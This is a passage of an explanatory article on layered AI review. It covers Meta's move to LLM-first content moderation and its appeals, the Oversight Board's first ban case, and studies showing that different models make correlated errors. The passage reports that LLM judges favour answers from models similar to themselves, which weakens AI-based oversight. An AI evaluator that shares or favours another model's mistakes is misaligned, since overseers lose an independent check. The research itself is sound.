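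Appeals only correct mistakes that users contest. In December 2024, Meta removed millions of posts a day. It estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one to two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. Suppose that 1,500 of 10,000 removals are mistakes. If a fifth of the wronged users appeal and the reviewer restores two-thirds of their posts, 200 posts return and 1,300 stay down. The platform may count those 1,300 as correct removals because no appeal overturned them.

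### From second opinion to first reviewer

Meta started by giving LLMs a limited role. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced that they would "provide a second opinion on some content before we take enforcement actions" (Tech Policy Press). Meta also promised to demand more confidence before removing a post and to require agreement from several reviewers more often (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In this role, an LLM is a second layer that can prevent a harmless post from being removed. The main new risk is that it clears a harmful one.

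By May 2025 Meta was also using LLMs to screen out posts that it was "highly confident" were harmless, according to WYSU's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025). Meta said the models already did better than people in some policy areas.

In March 2026 Meta announced a much larger change. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a phased move to "AI-first enforcement", which would begin only once the models had consistently beaten the existing systems in all of Meta's tests. People would still write the policies, train and test the models, and make the most complex decisions. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would also cut its use of outside moderators from companies such as Accenture. Meta planned to deploy the new systems over "the next few years", according to RTÉ.

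According to Financial Times figures cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026), LLMs had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. The half refers to requests people would otherwise have handled, so it excludes the many posts that software already removed without any review.

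Accounts of the Financial Times report give different years for the change. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts it in 2025. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary from the day of the report, says it happened "this year" and attributes the figure to people familiar with the plans. 2026 is more likely, because Meta wrote in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), dated March, that it was only beginning to deploy the more advanced systems.

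Some Meta employees object to the speed of the switch to AI moderation. One insider said that the models still removed harmless posts or quietly hid them from other users, and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout, according to The Decoder. Staff also complained that Meta had too few measures of the models' performance, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, but Meta denies this. The insiders expect the switch to save billions of dollars a year. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says that the models are better.

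Meta also changed models during the rollout. The Decoder reports that the company had used Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Such a switch can greatly change the error rate. In Tan and colleagues' fraud tests, described earlier, a newer model caught much less fraud than its predecessor. Meta says it tests every model in several phases before deployment, but it doesn't give separate error rates for Gemini and Muse Spark.

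### What Meta's figures leave open

Meta told the Financial Times that its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations. Both figures could be correct even if the models remove more harmless posts than people did. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 flagged posts, 300 of which break the rules.

| | Human reviewers | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught (of 300) | 240 | 264 |
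| Violations missed | 60 | 36 |
| Harmless posts removed (of 700) | 60 | 68 |
| All errors | 120 | 104 |

The models catch 10% more violations and make 13% fewer errors overall, but they wrongly remove eight more posts. Wrongful removals would fall with other starting numbers, or if Meta counted only wrongful removals as errors. Judging the effect on users would require separate rates for wrongful removals and missed violations, ideally for each language and type of violation.

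Meta published more impressive results in March. AI systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. If Meta measured errors the same way in both cases, the 13% average means the models improved much less in other areas, or even got worse in some. In another test, an AI system improved detection rather than review by stopping 5,000 attempts a day to steal users' login details, none of which existing review teams had caught.

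Meta says it compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying the model. These reviewers are probably more accurate than the average contractor. But if a reviewer and the model make the same mistake, the comparison counts the model's decision as correct, as in Hawk's test of money-laundering alerts.

Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of posts and other items that users produced in a quarter. Most content is harmless and stays up, so this rate would be low even if a large share of removals were wrong. For example, if users produced 200 billion items in a quarter and Meta removed five million a day, it would remove 450 million in total. If 15% of those removals were mistakes, Meta would have wrongly removed 67.5 million items, or about 0.03% of all content.

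Even the definition of a correct decision can change. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributed the apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples used for the estimate. It planned to use AI tools for this measurement in its next reports. If those tools miss the same violations as the models that enforce the rules, the prevalence estimates will leave those violations out.

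### How old mistakes become the new model's habits

Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise. These decisions are plentiful and show how reviewers applied the rules to real posts, but they also include the reviewers' mistakes.

A model trained on reviewers' past decisions can avoid their occasional mistakes but make their common ones every time. Imagine 1,000 posts that quote a racist insult in order to condemn it, on a platform whose rules allow this. Hurried reviewers overlook the context and remove 700 of them. A model that learns only to make the most likely decision will remove all 1,000. If the reviewers had removed only 300, the same model would have correctly left every post up.

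Appeals would also correct fewer mistakes. If another person reviews each of the 700 wrongly removed posts and is just as likely to overlook the context, that person will restore about 30%, or 210. If a model with the same training as the first reviews the appeals, it will restore none of the 1,000. This is an extreme case of the problem described earlier, in which correlated errors mainly leave innocent people under suspicion.

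A real LLM wouldn't be this rigid. It can also read the platform's written policy, and its general training teaches it a great deal about language, so it may recognise a condemnation that reviewers overlooked. Meta's models are supposed to understand satire and changing language better than older classifiers do. The Oversight Board's four co-chairs are more cautious. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcome AI's potential to prevent wrongful removals but warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want regular audits of the models' performance, and they want people to help retrain the models.

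Appeal records also leave out everyone who didn't appeal. If a group of users rarely contests removals, perhaps because they don't expect to win, few of the mistakes against them will appear in the records. A model trained on those records will have few examples showing that the wrongly removed posts were harmless.

### A ban that the Board upheld

In June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent account ban, which involved both missed threats and complaints about appeals. Meta had banned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers in 2025. Two of the account's posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board found that the two posts were credible threats and that the ban was correct.

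However, Meta had not reviewed either threat swiftly. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew, who twice passed her complaints to internal teams. After the first complaint, Meta removed a post that insulted her and gave the account a strike. It identified the threats and banned the account only after the second complaint. The Board pointed out that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

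Meta had already restricted the account ten times, and seven of those restrictions lasted 30 days. But they only stopped the owner from broadcasting live, so he could still post.

A better appeals process would not have helped the journalist, because a user can appeal only after Meta has acted. She needed the first layer to flag the threats, or a reviewer to read her complaint promptly. A more sensitive AI detector might have flagged them, and Meta claims that its models catch more violations. But the case provides little evidence about how well LLMs perform, because the Board doesn't attribute the delay to any particular AI system.

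The Board also received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, most of them from users who had lost accounts and didn't understand why or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material when they had never posted anything like it. Many also thought automated systems had made the decisions, even on appeal. Others could not appeal, or paid for a service that includes support staff and still got no useful help.

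These comments can't show how often Meta makes mistakes. People with a grievance are the most likely to write, some may have broken the rules, and few can know whether software or a person rejected their appeal. The Board calls the accounts of near-instant rejections anecdotal. But it has received similar complaints since it started taking cases in 2020, and they helped persuade it to set out principles for fair appeals.

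One principle is that an appeal isn't effective if it repeats the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". The Oversight Board wants users to be able to explain in writing why a decision was wrong, and it wants platforms to prioritize human review in borderline cases. A written explanation can give the reviewer information that the first layer lacked, for example that a stranger had taken over the account. One commenter on the Board's *Public Comments Portal* complains that Meta's appeal form has no space for an explanation.

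These principles don't bind Meta. The Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations, as Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* notes.

### Who decides an appeal against a ban?

Meta's March 2026 plan lists "making the final decision on appeals of account disablement" among the tasks that people perform. Its announcement that month was vaguer and said that people would "play a key role" in important decisions, as Engadget reported. European Union law also gives Meta a reason to keep people involved, because it bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

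Individual cases seem hard to reconcile with Meta's statement. In September 2026 a Toronto woman lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and she couldn't appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post that draws on Canadian news reports. She could reach only chatbots at Meta, not a person.

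In an American case, Meta told a 19-year-old that his account had broken its rules on child sexual exploitation and rejected his appeal within minutes. After a television station asked about the ban, Meta's teams reviewed the account and found that the company had removed it by mistake, TechRound reports.

A reply within minutes suggests that software made the decision, because a person would have had to pick up the case almost immediately. But a reviewer with a short queue and a recommendation on the screen could also close a case that quickly. Human review doesn't guarantee the right result. In a 2025 case reported by the BBC and quoted on Slashdot, a human moderator reportedly checked a man's ban and upheld it, but Instagram later restored the account and apologised.

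Several explanations would fit both Meta's statement and the complaints. Software might reject most appeals early, so that people make the "final" decision only in cases that get further. Or people might approve a model's recommendations so quickly that the user sees no difference from an automated decision. Some of the comments may also describe an older process, since at least some were written before Meta published its plan. That wouldn't explain the Toronto ban, which came six months after the plan.

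Meta could settle much of this by publishing how many banned users appeal, how many of those appeals a person reads, how long that person spends on each and how often the ban is reversed. The reversal rate alone would be ambiguous, because a rate of 5% could mean that the first decisions were excellent or that reviewers repeated the errors in them. A better test would be to give a random sample of rejected appeals to experienced reviewers who don't know the earlier decisions.

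The Board may know more than the public about Meta's LLM-based enforcement system. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, published in October 2026, it announced a study that will draw on early, confidential access to the system. It asked for advice on when such systems should pass cases to people, how appeals should work and how to audit the models. The study could provide the first outside assessment of Meta's system, although confidentiality may limit how many error rates the Board can publish.

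Meta can provide fast human review when it is under enough pressure. Wallace reports that during Brazil's 2026 presidential election, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. By then a campaign had complained to the court and a judge could fine the company, and few ordinary users can put that kind of pressure on Meta.

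Even a fast correction can come too late. On 17 October 2026, at the height of a national day of action, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement. The suspension lasted about 90 minutes, but the organisers could not use the account for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that its security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. By this account the mistake came from a network security system, so it is weak evidence about the LLMs that judge posts. It does show that Meta can take a day to work out why its software suspended an account.

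### A filter that asks two different questions

AI developers use a similar chain on conversations with their own models. In OpenAI's misuse filter, described earlier, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model judges which of them are dangerous. If a student asks how vaccines work, the classifier is right to flag the conversation and the reasoning model is right to clear it. A model that reviews a removed post, by contrast, has the same task as the first layer. Giving the layers different tasks should reduce the number of harmless conversations that both get wrong. It doesn't help when a dangerous request is in coded language that the classifier fails to recognise as biology.

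The error rates given earlier for this filter all measure missed content. For users, it matters more how often the reasoning model mistakes harmless conversations for dangerous ones. If dangerous conversations are as rare as the laundered transfers in the first example, even a 1% rate would mean nearly all the conversations it stops are harmless. If OpenAI banned users over those conversations, nearly all the banned users would be harmless too.

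## Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different AI models make many of the same mistakes, even when separate companies built them. In published tests, the correlation between two language models' errors is usually between about 0.25 and 0.5, and it sometimes exceeds 0.7. By the joint-error formula given earlier, a second layer whose errors are this correlated with the first layer's still corrects some of the first layer's mistakes, but far fewer than it would if their errors were independent. Most of these tests use exam questions or judgements about text, and only a few involve a fraud or money-laundering detector.

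### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and a Swedish railway system switched its signals to red if its two programs disagreed. The method relied on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently.

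Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities worked from the same specification, which they were told not to discuss. Each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their results with a trusted reference program's.

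Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together in each of two tests. One pair of programs, from different universities, failed together 325 times, compared with about two times expected by chance.

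Many of the students made the same mistakes without copying. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

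Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed it. They had originally written that the result might not extend to other programs, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one, though by less than the independence assumption predicts.

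### Why separate work can fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the share of all programs that fail on a given input. Two programs picked at random will both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this gives:

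P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

If programs failed independently, the chance that two both fail would be the squared mean. Variance is never negative, so differences in difficulty can only raise that chance. On average, programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. A particular pair can still fail together less often than average, and may even have no failures in common.

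Suppose two models review items of which 90% are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Share of items | One model fails | Both models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard items | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All items | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

Each model fails on 5.9% of items. If their errors were independent, both would fail on the same item 0.35% of the time. The true figure is about 2.5%, seven times higher, although neither model influences the other. When the first model makes a mistake, the item is hard 85% of the time, so the second model also fails on 43% of the items the first one gets wrong. The correlation between their errors is 0.39.

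This kind of overlap remains even when a bank buys its second layer from another vendor. If an honest trading company's payments look exactly like a launderer's in the bank's records, the case will be hard for any model that uses only those records.

Hard cases also limit how much a bank can gain by adding models and taking a majority vote. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, when five would be enough if programs failed independently. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

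### What hundreds of language models get wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. The study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

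Some pairs of models agreed on wrong answers much more often than others. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same underlying architecture. On HELM, the difference for models from the same developer was only 2.2 points.

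Accuracy mattered more on HELM. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 13.5 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average than if both were average. One possible reason is that the questions good models still get wrong tend to have a tempting wrong answer.

The 60% figure covers only cases in which both models are wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a bank's reviewer will repeat the detector's mistakes. A decision to clear or uphold a flag also has only one wrong answer. Two models that are both wrong about a flag therefore always agree, so the useful measure is how often both are wrong.

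The résumé task in the same study is closer to reviewing an alert. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers rated a quarter of the résumé-job pairs by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of these differences may not be mistakes, because whether a candidate fits a job is partly a matter of opinion.

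Exam questions have a similar problem, because some answer keys are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions to which all or nearly all of 37 models gave the same "incorrect" answer, and found that the test itself was sometimes flawed. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, add that new benchmarks often copy such errors from old ones. But bad answer keys can't explain all of the overlap in models' errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found an error correlation of 0.28 on simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", where almost all the labels are correct.

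### Adjusting agreement for chance

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they agree, but this makes accurate models look more alike than they are. If two models' errors are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions when each is right 90% of the time, but on only 50% when each is right half the time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

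CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree exactly that often, and a CAPA of 1 means they always agree. If the two 90% accurate models agree on 91% of questions, their CAPA is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Two models that are each 60% accurate would have the same CAPA if they agreed on 76% of questions. For yes-or-no decisions by equally accurate models that give no probabilities, CAPA equals the correlation r between their errors.

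CAPA also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer. If one model assigns "fraud" a probability of 51% and another assigns it 49%, their verdicts differ even though their estimates are nearly the same.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study how language models judge other models' work. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to exam questions without seeing the answer key. The judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after adjusting for accuracy, so a judge will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from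 Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% right compared with 41%.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers could not establish why, although harder questions seemed to explain little of the trend.

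More accurate models can make fewer joint mistakes even when their errors are more correlated, so lower correlation alone isn't a reason for a bank to choose weaker models. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of items, with an error correlation of 0.3. Both are wrong on 8.8% of items. If two better models are each wrong on 5%, with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%. However, the second model in the better pair repeats 62% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 44% in the weaker pair.

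### Nine judges, two votes

Some teams ask several models and take a vote, expecting the models to correct one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much independent information such a panel contains. Nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

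The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes, where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of n correlated votes. With r at 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, independent votes. Kohli also ran a test in which the judges chose the better of two answers. In that test r was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / 4.52, or 1.99, votes. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/r, which is about 2.6 votes at a correlation of 0.391.

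On the sentence pairs, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, its answer was still wrong 9% of the time, so a bank shouldn't treat an answer as nearly certain just because several models agree on it.

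The models mostly shared difficulties that people didn't have. Kohli found that the items' difficulty for people, measured by how much the 100 people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on this test. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation would instead predict shared errors on items that people also find hard. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth about four to six votes, which suggests that human reviewers can add information that another model would not.

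Other tests in 2026 also support the low number of effective votes, but their results differ on whether voting helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested 21 combinations of models and prompts on labels for online products, found an average error correlation of 0.36 and about 2.6 effective votes. Its panel still outperformed every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

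Models in a flag-and-clear chain don't vote, so the number of effective votes is of little direct use here. But Kohli's figures, an average error rate of 32% and a correlation of 0.391, imply that a second judge would also be wrong on about 59% of the items that the first got wrong.

### Does a different developer help?

Using another developer's model for the second layer usually lowers the correlation between the two layers' errors a little. In Kohli's panel, r was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, 0.53 against 0.34. But the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

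A lower correlation also may not prevent many joint mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues, two of whom work at the American bank Capital One, had 15 open models judge whether statements were true, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it didn't fall at all. Much of the overlap came from how often each model erred on its own, which switching to a different family doesn't necessarily reduce. The share of false statements accepted by both models ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a bank would learn more from testing the two models it plans to use than from checking who made them.

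The errors of recent top models can overlap even more. *FinGREAT* (2026) had 44 models classify 483 passages of financial text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each misclassified 35 passages, and 27 of these (77%) were the same. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. Some of the passages may be ambiguous, but only two were misclassified by all 44 models, so most of the 27 were classified correctly by at least one other model.

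Changing only the prompt seems to reduce shared errors less than changing the model does. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared errors on three text-classification tasks, and in one, the two largest overlaps were between runs of the same model with different prompts. In Kohli's panel, rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

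For two models, the error rates and the correlation between their errors determine how often both are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that this does not hold for three or more models. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, but it suggests that a team using three or more layers should count directly how often all of them fail together.

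### When an LLM reviews a different kind of model

Most of these tests compare language models with each other, but banks mostly use rules or trained classifiers as their first layer. *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common fraud classifiers in industry are gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees learned from past transactions. An LLM learns mainly from text, so there is reason to expect its errors to overlap less with those of gradient-boosted trees than with another LLM's.

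Using a different kind of model isn't enough by itself to prevent shared mistakes, though. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev, a fast model that returns only probabilities, against three LLMs on essays, chatbot replies and other texts. When Jev made its most confident mistakes, the LLMs gave the same answer in 96% of cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight. The study used human ratings as the right answers, and the raters may have followed conventions that the written instructions left out.

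*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) found less overlap in a test on product reviews. It compared a small model built to label text with three LLMs. Of the reviews that either the small model or a given LLM misread, both misread only about 24%. The published rates imply that both models misread roughly 2% of all reviews, the small model alone misread another 5% to 6%, and the LLM alone misread just over 1%. An LLM that reviewed the small model's mistakes would therefore correct about 70% of them, while the small model would correct only about 40% of the LLM's.

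*AMLworld-Compact* (2026) has the most relevant data for banks. It compares a conventional machine-learning detector with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on simulated transactions. The table shows the cases where only one of them was right.

| | Only the detector was right | Only the LLM was right |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit transactions | 59 | 410 |
| Innocent transactions | 2,064 | 23 |

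The LLM and the detector clearly make different mistakes, but having the LLM review only the detector's flags would make very little use of this difference. If its judgements stayed the same, the LLM would correctly clear 23 innocent transactions and wrongly clear 59 illicit ones. It would not receive the 410 illicit transactions that it alone recognised, because the detector did not flag them. The LLM would be more useful as an additional detector, but it would then also flag 2,064 innocent transactions that the detector had rightly passed. These counts come from a specially selected sample, so the proportions in ordinary traffic could be quite different.

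Errors can also be independent because a model is bad at the task. If a reviewer guessed at random, its errors would be uncorrelated with any detector's. *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025) found that LLMs given raw transaction data did far worse than conventional fraud models, and one did no better than random guessing on one dataset. The LLMs improved when the researchers gave them a few informative features and similar past cases.

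There is some evidence that LLMs can help catch fraud that a conventional detector misses. Qu and colleagues at eBay gave LLMs a summary of how a detector made its decisions and asked them to propose rules for catching the fraud it missed. The rules raised recall by 2.26% on average at the same precision. No single LLM helped reliably, so the researchers combined suggestions from three.

By contrast, Sharma's test of 60 difficult payments, described earlier, suggests that different models do make the same mistakes. The classifier misjudged 17 of the payments, and the LLM agent repeated 15 of those mistakes. If their errors had been independent, it would have repeated about six. But the agent could see the classifier's score and the reasons for it, so it may have followed the classifier instead of reaching the same wrong conclusions by itself.

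## Is a person who sees the AI's recommendation an independent check?

A person who sees the AI's recommendation before deciding is only partly an independent check. People tend to move towards the recommendation, so they repeat some of the AI's mistakes that they would have avoided alone. In experiments with deliberately wrong advice, the share of people it misled ranged from under a tenth to more than half. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security practitioners ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater risk than the false statements the models produce.

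### How a recommendation steers the reviewer

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust too little. An analyst who opens an alert marked "recommended: close" starts from closing it and needs a reason not to. Officials in Catalonia similarly start from RisCanvi's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend, which they then confirm or change. According to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), they disagree with the estimate only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners rated high-risk go on to reoffend. That much agreement looks excessive, but it doesn't prove bias, because 18% may still be well above the average prisoner's risk.

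The AI also selects what the analyst reads. A summary of the trading company's transfer might mention its online shop and regular supplier but leave out that the company is only six months old. Even an analyst who can spot a weak argument in the summary has to open the file to find facts it omits.

Agreeing with the AI is also nearly always right. In the earlier payment example, one in 450 of the AI's closures was wrong. A reviewer who checks 100 closures a day would see a wrong one about every four and a half working days. They would rarely hear about the ones they missed unless the bank used seeded cases.

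Quotas add to the pressure to agree with the AI, because disagreeing usually means more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Fraud analysts interviewed for *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) said they aimed to be as fast and precise as possible. One double-checked the AI's explanations but expected to speed up as trust in them grew.

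### When agreeing is sensible

A high rate of agreement with the AI isn't in itself automation bias, because following a tool that is right more often than the reviewer can prevent mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, used a narrower measure than agreement, counting how often people abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong advice. This happened to about 7% of correct judgements. Time pressure didn't make it more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) adds that a test should also count how often people leave correct output alone. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

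Some AI help passes both tests. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking whether creditors had met the requirements for winning an uncontested case. An AI assistant that cited the documents raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut review time by over 25%. Precision generally rose, with no sign that recall fell.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) found a similar benefit in a small security experiment, in which the AI pointed out which features of an alert mattered. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5%, and the time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds. The share of participants who recognised the false alarms rose from zero without help to 54% with one round of guidance. With several rounds, however, accuracy was no better than with no guidance. Only about 13 people seem to have taken part, judging by the percentages.

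Advice can raise accuracy on average and still lower it when the advice is wrong. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the advice would help on average if it were right more than about 26% of the time. For students, whose accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%. These thresholds treat all errors as equally bad, but a bank that fears missed crimes would give those errors more weight.

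Adding a person to an accurate AI can also make the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, and the losses were in decision-making tasks. Combinations did better where people outperformed the AI on their own, as MIT Sloan explains. A bank should therefore compare the decisions its reviewers make with the AI's help against both the AI's own decisions and those the reviewers would make unaided.

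### What the reviewer adds

Suppose the bank in the payment example asks a person to review all 18,022 alerts that its AI recommends closing, 40 of which concern crimes. The error rates here are illustrative. Without seeing the recommendation, the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong closures. When the alerts are marked "recommended: close", the reviewer catches only 30%, but the share of innocent alerts needlessly reopened also falls, from 10% to 1%.

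| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer sees "recommended: close" |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes recovered (of 40) | 32 | 12 |
| Crimes still closed | 8 | 28 |
| Innocent alerts reopened (of 17,982) | 1,798 | 180 |
| Share of all decisions that are right | 90.0% | 98.8% |

If the bank had tested the AI and the reviewer separately, it would expect to miss 1% of its 800 flagged crimes, because the AI wrongly closes 5% and the reviewer fails to catch a fifth of those. It actually misses 3.5%. The reviewer's skill hasn't changed, but the reviewer's mistakes have become correlated with the AI's.

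The review still recovers 12 crimes, but at five minutes an alert it takes about 1,500 hours, or 125 hours for each recovered crime. A reviewer working at the same speed without seeing the recommendation would need 47 hours for each. Overall accuracy doesn't show this loss because the recommendation prevents over 1,600 needless reopenings and causes the reviewer to miss only 20 more crimes.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

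The 70% in the example is high but possible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

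Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues ran the experiment closest to content moderation, reported in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). They asked 450 people in Germany to find and report two illegal posts in a feed of 12, and to choose the law that each one broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested law with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws, with none preselected. Both kinds of AI help were right about one of the illegal posts and wrong about the other.

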